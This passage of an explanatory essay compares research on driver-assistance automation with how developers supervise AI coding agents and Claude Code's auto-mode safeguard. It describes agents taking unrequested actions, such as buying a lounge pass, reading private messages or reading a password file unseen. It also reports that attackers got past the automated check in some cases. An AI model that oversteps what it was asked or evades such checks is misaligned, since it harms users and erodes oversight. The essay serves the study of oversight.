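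The testers may have been unusually careless, since no real project was at stake. Early in a session they stopped about 17% of the commands, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped only about 5%. That decline is a sign of fatigue or habit rather than adaptation to a safeguard, since the testers had none. Developers also review plans more closely than permission prompts. In ordinary use they approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, chose the commands. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

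A safeguard could also change how much people delegate. Business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If they also delegate riskier work, they could lose some of the safety gain even though each action is better protected, much as a driver with good brakes might take longer trips in bad weather.

### Do users overestimate the safeguard?

This premise has the least evidence. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners are unsure what agents do out of sight, which is different from being overconfident. Wu and colleagues found no link between the autonomy developers granted and the safeguards they used, in any of 110 comparisons. If safeguards made people relax, developers with more safeguards should tend to grant more autonomy. The test is weak, though, because cautious developers may both add safeguards and grant less autonomy, which would hide the effect.

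*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest experiment. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. Another saw only the actions an automated reviewer passed on. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

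| Group | People | Approved when asked about an unrequested action | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 40% | 40% |
| Automated reviewer | 44 | 46% | 46% |
| Own rules | 35 | 67% | 60% |

People with their own rules approved the most, perhaps because having rules made them feel protected. They may equally have felt that being asked was enough protection, since they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. Yan did not measure what they believed the rules would stop. Yan also recruited part of this group later than the others.

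The group with the automated reviewer is closer to a driver with an assistance system. Because the reviewer let eight harmless actions through, 70% of the prompts these people saw concerned unrequested actions, compared with 39% for people who saw everything. They had good reason to be more suspicious, but they were, if anything, slightly less so. The 6-point difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18 by a simple test that overstates the certainty), so it is at most a hint of adaptation.

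### Where driving is a poor guide

A driver who stops paying attention may be injured, whereas a developer who approves a bad command may lose some work or cause someone else to lose data. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the 65 people who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Fear of injury may limit how far drivers adapt to assistance, with no similar limit for developers.

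Drivers also get constant feedback as they feel the wheel move and see the gap close, whereas an agent can read a password file without leaving any trace in the code it delivers. Only 20% of the developers surveyed kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them. Learning from improved outcomes, as Kovordányi describes it, could mislead people more when they supervise agents, because bad outcomes may stay hidden for months. Seeing a failure can restore people's attention, according to the interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Drivers in Munich who had experienced their system's limits likewise responded sooner when it failed.

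A developer supervising an agent usually has more time to respond than a driver does. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking for manual approval. This is a takeover request, but the agent waits, so the developer can spend ten minutes finding out what happened. Takeover times measured in seconds therefore have little relevance to agents that stop and ask. A closer parallel to driving is a silent failure, in which the check lets a harmful action through and the agent carries on. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted over 45 minutes.

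Agents' safeguards also change faster than cars do, so a user's mental model of them may be out of date within weeks. After outside testers attacked auto mode, for example, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Attackers can also search for whatever the check still misses, unlike a hazard for ACC such as a stationary queue.

No experiment yet directly links research on driver assistance to the supervision of AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on automation research to warn that overseeing a capable agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires, but it doesn't test this experimentally. A direct test would vary what developers believe about a safeguard separately from what it does. Researchers would plant some harmful actions that the safeguard covers and others that it doesn't, then observe over several weeks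 whether developers stop checking for the covered actions but keep checking for the others.
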